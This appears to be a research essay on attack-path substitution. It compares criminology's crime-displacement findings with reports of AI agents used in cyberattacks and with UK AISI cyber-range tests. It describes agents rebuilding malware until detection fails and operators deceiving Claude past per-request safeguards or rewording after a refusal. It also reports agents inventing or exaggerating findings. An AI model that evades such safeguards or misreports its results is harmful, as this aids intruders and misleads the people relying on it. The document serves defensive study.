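Studies of burglary, car theft, drug dealing and other common crimes mostly find less substitution (which criminologists call displacement) than the terrorism studies do. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make a particular crime more difficult, riskier or less rewarding. They concluded that displacement was the exception, and that where it occurred, it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime the project achieved.

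They also looked for the opposite effect, a fall in crime among places or targets that the project did not protect, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. In a burglary prevention scheme in Liverpool, untreated homes nearby benefited along with the treated ones. Offenders may overestimate how far a control extends or decide that finding another target is too much trouble.

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for police, groups the results by what offenders might have changed. One evaluation could examine several kinds of change, so the 102 evaluations provided 572 examinations.

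| What might change | Examinations | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The examinations of place account for the near tie in the last row. In the other 300 examinations, evaluators observed displacement 28% of the time and diffusion 17%. Those rows are closer to computer security, where distance hardly hinders an intruder and intruders usually change method or target instead. Those rows also have less evidence. Only 49 examinations looked at whether offenders changed method, the change that a point mitigation most directly encourages.

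Even for method, evaluators saw no displacement in almost four out of five examinations. They may have missed some, because most evaluations compare a treated area with its surroundings over a fairly short period and would not detect a burglar who moved to another city, waited a year or turned to credit card fraud. Still, a great deal of displacement would have to be hidden to support the common belief that crime always goes somewhere else. Someone defending a house or a shop could reasonably expect a single well-chosen control to do some lasting good.

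### Why people don't switch freely

Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, proposed an explanation that fits both the terrorism studies and the reviews of ordinary crime. They treat offending as a choice, and argue that each kind of crime has "choice-structuring properties", meaning the opportunities, drawbacks and rewards that make it attractive to some people and not to others. For thefts of cash, these properties include the likely takings, the expertise and equipment needed, the time and planning involved, whether the offender needs accomplices, and the risk of arrest. Others are whether the theft requires steady nerves, whether the offender has to confront a victim, and how the offender judges the act morally.

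An offender blocked from one crime will consider another only if it suits their skills, resources and motives, so two crimes with the same goal can be poor substitutes. Someone who steals from parked cars may be unwilling to rob a pedestrian, and skill at forging cheques doesn't help with burglary.

This helps explain the hijacking results. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler point out that hijackings and other hostage-taking can both produce ransoms, prisoner releases and a great deal of publicity. An armed group that wanted these things, and already had weapons and members willing to hold hostages, could switch to kidnapping without needing much else. A lone passenger who wanted to reach Havana had no such alternative, so a metal detector could be a chokepoint for the passenger but only a minor obstacle for the group.

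Researchers cited in *Displacement* (Hesseling, 1994) suggest that offenders are most likely to switch when they already know the other targets, or when the other crime shares the properties of the one they gave up. In interviews published by the criminologists Bennett and Wright in 1984, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity after something prevented a burglary. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

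Switching therefore also involves finding accomplices and putting up with more effort or fear. These difficulties have often made controls more effective, although nobody designed the controls to rely on them.

### Two digital cases

Some of those frictions are already weaker online. Criminals had long used macros, which are small programs inside Office documents, to install malware on the computers of people who opened email attachments. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. Proofpoint, an email security company, found that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly gives Proofpoint's counts as just under 70 campaigns in October and about 21 in June.

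The Record reports that campaigns using container files, which bundle other files together, or Windows shortcut files rose by 175% over the same months. The Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Threat Actors Evading MOTW for Malware Delivery* also reports a 173% rise from 2021 to 2022 in incidents and submitted samples involving container files. The data came from a centre that helps US state and local governments with security.

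The 66% fall and the 175% rise are from different starting numbers, so they don't show whether total attacks changed. Both figures are also for campaigns, each of which may infect thousands of machines or none. The block may well have protected many people, particularly if recipients opened the unfamiliar files less often. But the direction and speed of the change are fairly clear. Microsoft was still introducing the block in June and briefly withdrew it in July, so many attackers had changed method before it reached all users.

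The substitution was quick because attackers had to change so little. They could keep their mailing lists, the messages that persuaded people to open an attachment, and the malware that ran afterwards. In Cornish and Clarke's terms, the new method had almost the same properties as the old one. The Center for Internet Security observed that only a small number of attackers had switched at first and expected the rest to follow. Once a few groups have worked out an alternative, others can copy or buy it, as hijackers learned from news reports.

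The second case unfolded more slowly and is better measured. British banks and shops finished moving to chip cards with PINs in February 2006, which made it harder to use a stolen card in a British shop. The payments association APACS published losses on British cards by type of fraud. Its figures for 2004 and 2008, rounded here to the nearest million, are from before and after the change.

| Type of fraud on British cards | 2004 (£ million) | 2008 (£ million) |
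|---|---|---|
| Lost or stolen card | 114 | 54 |
| Card stolen in the post | 73 | 10 |
| Counterfeit card | 130 | 170 |
| Purchase without the card present | 151 | 328 |
| Identity theft | 37 | 47 |
| Total | 505 | 610 |

Losses from physically stolen cards fell by about £123 million a year, while losses from purchases online, by phone or by mail, where nobody inspects the card, rose by about £178 million. Counterfeiting fell at first, then rose as criminals used copied British cards in countries whose shops did not yet read chips. Criminals avoided the control by switching to a different kind of purchase or a different country.

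Only part of the rise was substitution. Online shopping grew quickly in those years, so online fraud would have grown even if British cards had never had chips. Total losses had fallen to £341 million by 2011, after more countries adopted chips and banks added checks to online purchases. Without the chips, the total might have been higher throughout. Böhme and Moore's case for waiting held up fairly well here, partly because fraud took years to move, which gave the banks time to respond.

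### A control that held

Enders, quoted by Bocchino, concluded from his work on terrorism that governments should reduce attackers' weapons, funds and recruits, because any kind of attack needs them. The argument is plausible, but none of the seven studies that Lum and colleagues accepted tested a freeze on terrorists' assets. Email spam provides better evidence for controlling a resource that many attack paths share.

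*Click Trajectories*, a 2011 paper by Kirill Levchenko and colleagues, traced the business behind spam from the message to the sale. The researchers collected three months of spam advertising medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They followed the links, identified the companies that registered the domain names and hosted the websites, and placed more than 100 orders to see who handled payment and delivery. Most defences at the time acted early in this process, by filtering messages or taking down websites.

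Spammers could get around those defences cheaply, because a new domain name cost a few dollars and many companies sold names and hosting. Merchant accounts were harder to replace. The researchers found that accounts at a handful of banks handled payment for 95% of the spam-advertised products in their data. To replace an account, a merchant had to find a bank willing to take on a risky business, satisfy the bank and the card network, pay fees and wait days or weeks. Customers wanted to pay by card, so a merchant that lost its account also lost the sales from messages that had already got through.

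Damon McCoy and colleagues followed these banking relationships for two years in *Priceless* (2012). They made their own purchases and studied campaigns in which brand owners bought goods from the sellers, identified the banks and complained to the card networks. Where the complaints were prompt and persistent, banks closed accounts and the sellers had trouble replacing them. Some sales programmes closed, while others survived by finding new banks or by screening orders more strictly to keep investigators from identifying the account, which also turned away some real customers.

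The sellers did try to replace closed bank accounts, but this was slow and cost them money. The control worked because the accounts came from outside banks, which could refuse to supply them. Skill at writing messages or registering domain names did not help a spammer whom a bank had refused. The brand owners also had to keep getting accounts closed, since closing only one would just have delayed the sellers.

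Payment was a chokepoint for this business but not for online crime in general. Extortionists later took ransoms in cryptocurrency, which needs no merchant account. Cryptocurrency was of little use to someone selling pills to ordinary shoppers, just as kidnapping was of little use to someone who wanted a flight to Cuba. Whether a stage is a chokepoint depends on the adversary's goals as well as their abilities.

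### Which of these frictions an agent may remove

These cases show which frictions held people back, but they can't show how much adversaries with agents substitute. Some of those frictions look more vulnerable to agents than others.

The need to learn new skills is probably the barrier to displacement most vulnerable to AI agents. Hesseling's review and Cornish and Clarke's argument both suggest that people stay close to what they already know. An agent that reliably supplied the missing skills would remove that barrier. The low displacement rates in the criminological reviews would then be a poor guide, because the offenders in those reviews did face the barrier.

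Discouragement may also weaken. More than half of Bennett and Wright's burglars said they would not look elsewhere after a failure, and a control prevented more crime when burglars gave up this way. Someone directing an AI agent may never learn that its first attempt failed, and so would not be discouraged by it. Diffusion of benefits would weaken for the same reason, since it depends on offenders overestimating a control or finding the alternatives too much trouble.

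Agents could also reduce the need for accomplices and nerve, though many online crimes already took little nerve. The larger change may be how quickly methods spread. Hijackings returned about five years after the metal detectors, and British card fraud shifted over several years, whereas the macro block lost much of its effect on delivery methods within months. Each adversary still has to learn of a shared method, understand it and make it work. An agent could shorten that last step for people who would otherwise have waited to buy a finished tool.

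Motive is a harder limit on substitution for agents to remove. An agent doesn't give an asylum seeker a reason to kidnap anyone, and a person who objects to violence may refuse to have an agent arrange it. But motive limits substitution less when two paths lead to the same money or data and the person directing the agent doesn't much care which it takes, as in many computer intrusions. Moral reluctance could also weaken if the person gives only a general instruction and never sees the victim.

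The need for someone else's consent seems to be the most durable obstacle in the record. An agent can fill in a bank's forms quickly, and perhaps convincingly, but the bank still decides whether to open the account and can close it later. Controls on other scarce inputs may be durable for the same reason, if suppliers are few and willing to refuse.

These differences make the human record a useful baseline. In Guerette's figures, evaluators saw offenders change method in 22% of the examinations that looked for it. A much higher rate among adversaries with agents would be evidence that single controls had weakened. The comparison would be rough, because burglars and computer intruders already differed before agents existed. It would be fairer to follow similar intruders, with and without agents, after the same control had stopped them, and record how many gave up, how many tried something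 else and how long they took.

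## What investigations of real misuse show

AI companies can see what adversaries ask for while they prepare and carry out an attack, which criminologists rarely could. Since 2025, several companies have published investigations of people who misused their models. These investigations are the most direct evidence on whether adversaries with agents have more attack paths and switch between them more easily.

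### 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using its Claude models in malicious cyber activity. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The study leaves out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match their activity to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Guru and colleagues summarized what each account had done, extracted the techniques from the summary and looked them up in the catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations.

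Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: how threatening the person appeared, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage the activity did or could have done. Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero in any one makes the total zero. The researchers chose addition so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still get a noticeable score. The score measures how much an account should worry a defender, not the chance that an attack will succeed.

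Together, the accounts used Claude for all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK and for 482 techniques and sub-techniques. The median account used 16. Guru and colleagues write that such a number might have suggested five years earlier that an operation was well-resourced and technically mature. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

A count of techniques is a poor guide to the number of paths an adversary has, so this is weaker evidence than it first seems that agents widen an adversary's repertoire. A single attack that used one technique for each of the 14 tactics would involve 14 techniques, so an adversary with 16 might have one path and two techniques left over. Another adversary with 16 might have two ways of doing each of eight stages, which in principle makes 256 paths. The study doesn't distinguish between these cases.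 It also counts only what people used Claude for, and leaves out whatever they could already do by themselves.

The median was 16 in both halves of the year. It would probably have risen if better models had been steadily widening each person's repertoire. The kind of help people wanted did change. Development of malware and other attack resources fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. Looking up accounts on a system, which usually means the adversary is already inside, rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Guru and colleagues found people with low and middling skills among those who had begun using Claude in live operations.

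### Breadth and orchestration

Accounts that used more techniques did not score much higher for risk. The correlation was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in risk scores. Technical skill had a similarly weak correlation of 0.28 after Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score. Both figures may understate the true relationship, because every account in the study had been banned, and correlations tend to be weaker within such a narrow group.

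Few adversaries used Claude throughout an attack. Of the 832 accounts, about 67% used it to develop malware and 84% to avoid detection, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. Moving through the network remains a chokepoint for an attacker who gains ten new ways in but still can't get beyond the first machine.

The 6.5% figure may understate the danger. Some adversaries move through networks with conventional software, and others don't need to because the first system they enter already holds what they want. The 54 accounts also had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique predicted a high score as well. The scoring method explains part of that gap because it gives extra weight to activities like this one.

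The highest-scoring case in the study, an espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, received the maximum score of 100. But it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration. GTG-1002's operators had built software around the model that fed the results of each stage into the next and let the agent decide what to try. For example, two adversaries might know the same 30 techniques. One asks a model for help with each stage and, when something fails, has to read the error, think of an alternative and ask again. The other has an agent that does all this unprompted, so switching techniques takes much less effort.

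On this reading, the study is weak evidence that adversaries who direct AI agents have a wider range of techniques, and somewhat better evidence that they can switch techniques with less effort. A defender would learn little from counting the techniques an adversary uses, and more from measuring how quickly the adversary tries a different one after a failure.

The evidence for orchestration is fairly limited. Neither the risk score nor ATT&CK had a separate category for it, so the argument depends largely on comparing one extreme case with everyone else. Having an agent was not enough to make someone dangerous. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but their risk profiles were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who used only the chat interface.

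### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002 in more detail. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

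Human operators chose the targets and set groups of Claude Code agents to work on several at once. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators stepped in at a few points to decide whether to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours to find a flaw and gain access, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. An operator who spent ten minutes on each four-hour attempt could supervise 24 of them in four hours.

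Anthropic estimated the agents' share of the work from the number, speed and pattern of requests, with activity peaking at several operations per second. It could see only what happened on Claude, so the agents' true share was smaller if the operators also worked by hand or with other models.

The group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security-testing software and put its own effort into connecting that software to the agents. Many other people could have assembled the same tools, but they lacked the group's way of using them against many targets with little supervision.

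The campaign also shows how a safeguard that judges one request at a time can fail. The operators misled Claude about who they were, and each task looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic eventually noticed because the activity went on for so long. It then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the organisations affected. By that time some intrusions had succeeded, and banning an account doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside a network. The group also appears to have passed its access to other teams.

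The agents made mistakes that slowed the campaign. They often exaggerated their findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Such errors add work to every attack path, because an adversary who switches to an alternative needs to know whether it worked. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, although agents have become more reliable since then.

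For most of the 30 targets, Anthropic neither confirmed an intrusion nor explained what had prevented one. A single control may have stopped the agents, or they may have tried several paths and failed on all of them. These possibilities have opposite implications for point mitigations, and the published account doesn't distinguish between them.

### Turning the cost of detection back on defenders

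A later campaign shows more clearly what happened after a control worked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a Russian espionage operation it calls GTG-20006. The attribution agrees with public reports about the group known as Midnight Blizzard. The group's plans and attacks covered more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, embassies, defence bodies and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied mail from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

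GTG-20006 used agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it, then prepared the new version for use. People stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden of detection back onto defenders. Espionage groups used to build a set of tools and use it until defenders learned to recognise it, then had to build another. Each new signature might take defenders a few days and set the adversary back several weeks, so detection was worth the effort even though it never kept anyone out permanently. If an agent can rebuild the tools, defenders still have to work on each signature, but the adversary has to do very little to replace them.

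A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose defenders need three days to recognise a new tool and distribute a signature, and the adversary then needs ten days to replace it. The adversary has a working tool for 3 days out of every 13, or 23% of the time. If an agent cuts the rebuilding to half a day, that rises to 3 days out of every 3.5, or 86%, even though the signature is as accurate as before. If defenders also needed only half a day, the adversary's share would fall to 50%.

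In the attack-path models, this is a fall in *d*, the control's own strength, because the adversary followed the same path with a different tool.

The case also undermines the Lockheed Martin team's assumption that intruders must reuse tools and infrastructure. GTG-20006 automated the rebuilding of its malware and much of the setup of new servers and domains, so it had less reason to reuse old ones.

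Anthropic's wording is more cautious than its headline claim. It writes that capable adversaries can outpace traditional detections "at least in theory", and that the threat is to "static detections alone". It does not report how often security products caught the malware, how long the agents took to rebuild it or what this cost. The case therefore shows that an adversary automated the cycle, but not that defenders now spend more on it than adversaries do.

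Controls that don't depend on recognising a file should also hold up better. The group mainly got in by tricking people into granting access to their cloud email through a genuine sign-in process, and rebuilding malware doesn't get around restrictions on such sign-ins. But GTG-20006 had other ways to reach its targets, including through companies that run Wi-Fi for hotel guests and through victims' messaging accounts. A well-funded espionage service could have used all of these methods before it had agents, so their range is weaker evidence of what agents change than the speed at which the group rebuilt its malware.

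CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the same campaign, but it draws on Anthropic's report and isn't a second source of evidence. Anthropic says Microsoft had described the hotel operation in July 2026. That is better corroboration of the attacks, but it doesn't confirm how much of the work agents did.

### What other investigators found

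Google's regular reports on how adversaries use AI show how quickly the practice changed. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that adversaries had begun to use malware that changes its behaviour while running. The May 2026 edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), described an agent that switched between tools based on its own reasoning during an operation against a Japanese technology firm and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. But adversaries still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting, as other users do, and their attempts to disguise malware with AI were often experimental.

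Google's warning in September 2026 was more serious. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a group, probably financially motivated, that broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents dealt with technical problems without an operator. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its title from John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, but he added "in some capacity", which could include only translating emails. In the same report, Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets.

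*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers' system studied newly released patches, worked out which flaws they fixed, and attacked organisations that had not installed them, with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. Patches have an unusual weakness as a point mitigation, because publishing one also reveals the flaw to adversaries. The faster an agent can exploit that information, the less time organisations have to install the patch.

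The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) contains similar warnings about a wider group of adversaries. ARTEX is a free program for security testers that turns a goal in ordinary language into work for a team of agents. Both criminals and state-backed groups have used it, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). The FBI says some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours, and that the program lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. Attackers who used it against financial institutions in South Korea took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

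Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, investigates breaches whether or not the intruder used AI. It traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures, and it did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

This may conflict less with the other reports than it seems. Anthropic also found that the attacks it investigated used familiar methods, such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) notes that Google's November report makes the same point. If an agent logs in with a stolen password, investigators will find the password and would attribute the breach to a human failure. They would probably be right, but they might never learn that the agent had tried twenty other things first.

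### What adversaries did after a failure

The claim about point mitigations is mainly about what happens when something blocks an adversary, and a few of these investigations describe such moments.

One case involves GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking and financial platforms and then turned to AI companies. After one method worked against an AI vendor, the criminal repeated it against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, making small adjustments for each. Switching targets evidently took little effort. But the criminal's stated goal was to use an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic reports that more than a dozen different attempts to reach it all failed. Anthropic is describing its own defences and doesn't explain whether one control stopped all the attempts or several did.

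The same report describes a Russian-speaking operator who was using Claude to write propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The operator asked for material naming real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator switched to a story based on anonymous sources. The refusal may have protected the people who would have been named, which matters a great deal, but it didn't stop the campaign. Because a person made this switch, the case is more like those in which people work around a control than the newer ones in which agents do.

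The agents' behaviour on victims' networks provides more general evidence. Markovic reports that the frameworks Google observed can change tactics according to how a target responds. The FBI's announcement of 5 December 2026, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks*, lists fast decisions, "rapid modifications of failed requests" and the use of newly discovered credentials as characteristics of attacks by agents. (The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI.) Rapid changes after a failure are what one would expect if switching tactics had become easier.

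Google found that attackers' current AI frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traffic and traces of code that make them easier to catch. Frequent, noisy attempts therefore make detection controls more valuable. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier as the underlying models improve, which would reduce this advantage.

Many of the extra paths also fail. After a software project released patches for two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and were probably written by AI. Someone who downloaded one at random would likely have gained nothing. An adversary whose agent can test them all would lose little by discarding the failures, while defenders have to spend time working out which ones are dangerous.

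Google also counted 22 previously unknown flaws that adversaries exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of 11 a month earlier that year and eight a month in 2025. If the August rate continues, adversaries will have more ways to attack that no signature or patch covers. But August may have been an unusual month, and the count doesn't show how many of the flaws AI helped to find.

### Who the investigators can see

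Each group of investigators has access to different evidence, and their samples are far from random.

| Investigator | What it can observe | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Requests to Claude and the model's replies | Work done by hand or with other models, and accounts it never caught |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Misuse of Google's Gemini models, evidence from breaches, attackers' exposed servers | Agents on private servers that nobody finds |
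| Mandiant | What intruders leave behind on victims' systems | Whether an agent did the work, and breaches that victims never notice |
| FBI | Reports from victims, its own investigations and published research | Intrusions that nobody reports |

Anthropic's data on misuse probably has substantial gaps. According to the FBI, the attackers' ARTEX installations that researchers analysed ran mostly on Chinese models, which were cheap and had no observable safeguards against such work. None of that activity would appear in a study of Claude accounts. Google learned of the fully automated attack because the attackers had left a server exposed, so more careful groups could have run similar attacks earlier without being detected.

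This could bias the results in either direction. The adversaries investigators miss may be more skilled than those they catch, or they may be using weaker models or doing nothing interesting enough to attract attention. The individual cases in Anthropic's September report have a more obvious bias, because the company chose the most notable and novel ones. It warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

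None of the studies compares its adversaries with similar ones who worked without agents in the same period. Anthropic believes that campaigns like those it describes would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but this is an informed judgement from investigating such campaigns, not a measurement. To tell how much an agent sped up a three-hour intrusion, one would need to know how long skilled people take against equally weak defences.

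Better detection may also have contributed to the rise from 33% to 56% in riskier accounts, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. If Anthropic became better at spotting work inside networks, for example, it would have banned more of the accounts doing that work even if the number of such accounts had stayed the same.

There was about one riskier account for every two low-risk ones in the first half of the study, and about 1.3 for every one in the second half. If the adversaries had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become roughly two and a half times as good at finding and documenting riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones, to produce that shift. Better detection could easily explain part of the rise. Explaining all of it would require a large improvement for a single year, though not an impossible one for a company that was expanding its detection systems.

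The most important missing figure is the share of blocked adversaries who tried something else. Without it, AI misuse can't be compared with Guerette's results for ordinary crime. The investigations of AI misuse describe cases of switching but don't show how often it happens. AI providers could calculate part of that rate from records they already hold, by counting how many accounts gave up after a refusal, how many rephrased the request and how many moved on to a different technique.

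## What stage-by-stage tests and full attack simulations show

Investigators of real misuse usually see only part of what an adversary tried. Researchers who build their own targets can record every attempt and test different models against the same defences. Some test a model on separate tasks, each representing one stage of an attack. Others build a whole simulated network and give the model only a goal, so it can try something else when a control blocks it. The two methods can give very different impressions of the same model.

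### Which stages cost the most

A security manager can't tell what to buy from an AI model's high score on a hacking puzzle. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to turn such scores into an estimate of how much a model lowers the cost of a real attack, and at which stage.

The researchers started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, across more than 20 countries. From these and records of major breaches, they derived seven typical attack chains, covering phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, exploitation of previously unknown flaws and two kinds of attack on websites. They preferred chains that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to become easier with AI.

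They then looked for bottlenecks, defined as stages that take at least 10% of an attack's resources. Ten of Google's offensive security experts studied thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds breach. For each stage, they estimated how many days a typical Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI tools, and its other costs.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of the attack's cost |
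|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

With so few cases, one attack can dominate an average. The last stage, actions on objectives, cost $525,000 on average with SolarWinds included and $16,500 without it.

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that defenders can best disrupt an attack at its bottlenecks. In an attack with these average shares, a model that halved the effort of weaponization would cut the total effort by 18%, while one that halved the effort of installation would cut it by less than 2%. AI could therefore help adversaries most at the bottlenecks, and a control that restored the lost effort would seem to help defenders most there.

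They proposed giving each model a cost-based score that would combine how long the model takes over a task, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs and how easily it can repeat the task against other targets. They compared this to measuring inflation with a basket of goods, because the typical attacks in the basket would change over time. They published success rates and a chart of likely savings by stage, but no dollar figures.

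Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges from the company Pattern Labs. It solved both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that the model did not give adversaries breakthrough abilities.

The score is now mainly of historical interest, but one reason for it is still relevant to switching. The model often fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations on something that wasn't working. It could use only 30 commands per challenge, which also left little room for a second approach. An adversary relying on such a model might have known about many paths but been unable to switch between them.

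### The way round a bottleneck

A bottleneck in this sense is specific to one path. The experts estimated the cost of what the historical attackers did, not what they would have done if something had stopped them. In the terms of the attack-path models, the survey shows how the cost of one path divides between its stages, but not C′, the cost of the lowest-cost path that avoids a control.

If an attack costs $100,000 and weaponization accounts for $36,000 of that, a control that doubles the cost of weaponization raises the total to $136,000. But if the adversary could reach the same goal for $110,000 by using a stolen password instead, the control has added only $10,000. A control that added $36,000 to delivery would add the full $36,000 if every affordable path used the same means of delivery, even though it would look like a worse choice because delivery accounts for only 8% of the attack's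 cost.

Bottlenecks also move between stages. If a model did all the weaponization at no cost, this attack would still cost about $64,000, and exploitation and delivery would both rise above the 10% threshold. Rodriguez and colleagues expected AI to alter the cost of each stage and adversaries to adapt, and they planned to keep updating the chains and the tests.

Their analysis is a sensible way to choose which abilities to watch for in new models. It is less useful for deciding where to put a control, because a stage that takes attackers a lot of effort can be easy to avoid.

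### Networks with a way in left open

Tests of whole networks let an agent look for its own way around obstacles. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that AISI moved towards them because public hacking challenges were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders do. AISI began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with realistic layouts, several operating systems and defensive tools.

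One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first studying the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

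Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. A newer version of the model finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

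Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was twice as good at "The Last Ones". But an adversary doesn't need a reliable agent if nobody notices the failures. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

An agent is much more likely to complete an attack this long if it has several methods for each step. If an agent has one method for each of 32 steps, and each method works 80% of the time, it will complete the whole attack about once in 1,260 attempts. An agent with a second, equally reliable and independent method for each step completes each step 96% of the time and the whole attack 27% of the time. With a third such method, an agent completes the whole attack 77% of the time. A test that tried one method at a time would score all three agents at 80%.

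"The Last Ones" could not show whether an agent would find a new path after defenders had closed the obvious one, because AISI had deliberately left a route through the network. The simulation also had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

### A network with no planned way in

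AISI's next test addressed the question of substitution much more directly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's hardest range so far, which simulates the IT network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers worked out in advance how an adversary might attack it, and experts reviewed the design's security. The aim was to test whether models can find and use an attack path that nobody has planted (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

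In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI then tested three OpenAI models on the range.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
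| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. $168 pays for about 40 minutes of an expert's time at the rate Rodriguez and colleagues used, $500,000 a year. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

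The designers of the network with no planned way in had tried to close every path they knew of, so the result helps show how much point mitigations are worth. Anyone who checked the controls against the designers' list of attacks would have had good reason to think the network secure, but the Astra models succeeded through a path missing from that list. Schneier had warned that people who draw attack trees may forget an attack, and the one forgotten here was available for a few hundred dollars.

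AISI also reports that both Astra models did original security research during the runs, testing their own hypotheses and building their own tools, something it had not seen in its ranges before. If agents can devise new techniques, defenders can't assume that adversaries will use only published ones.

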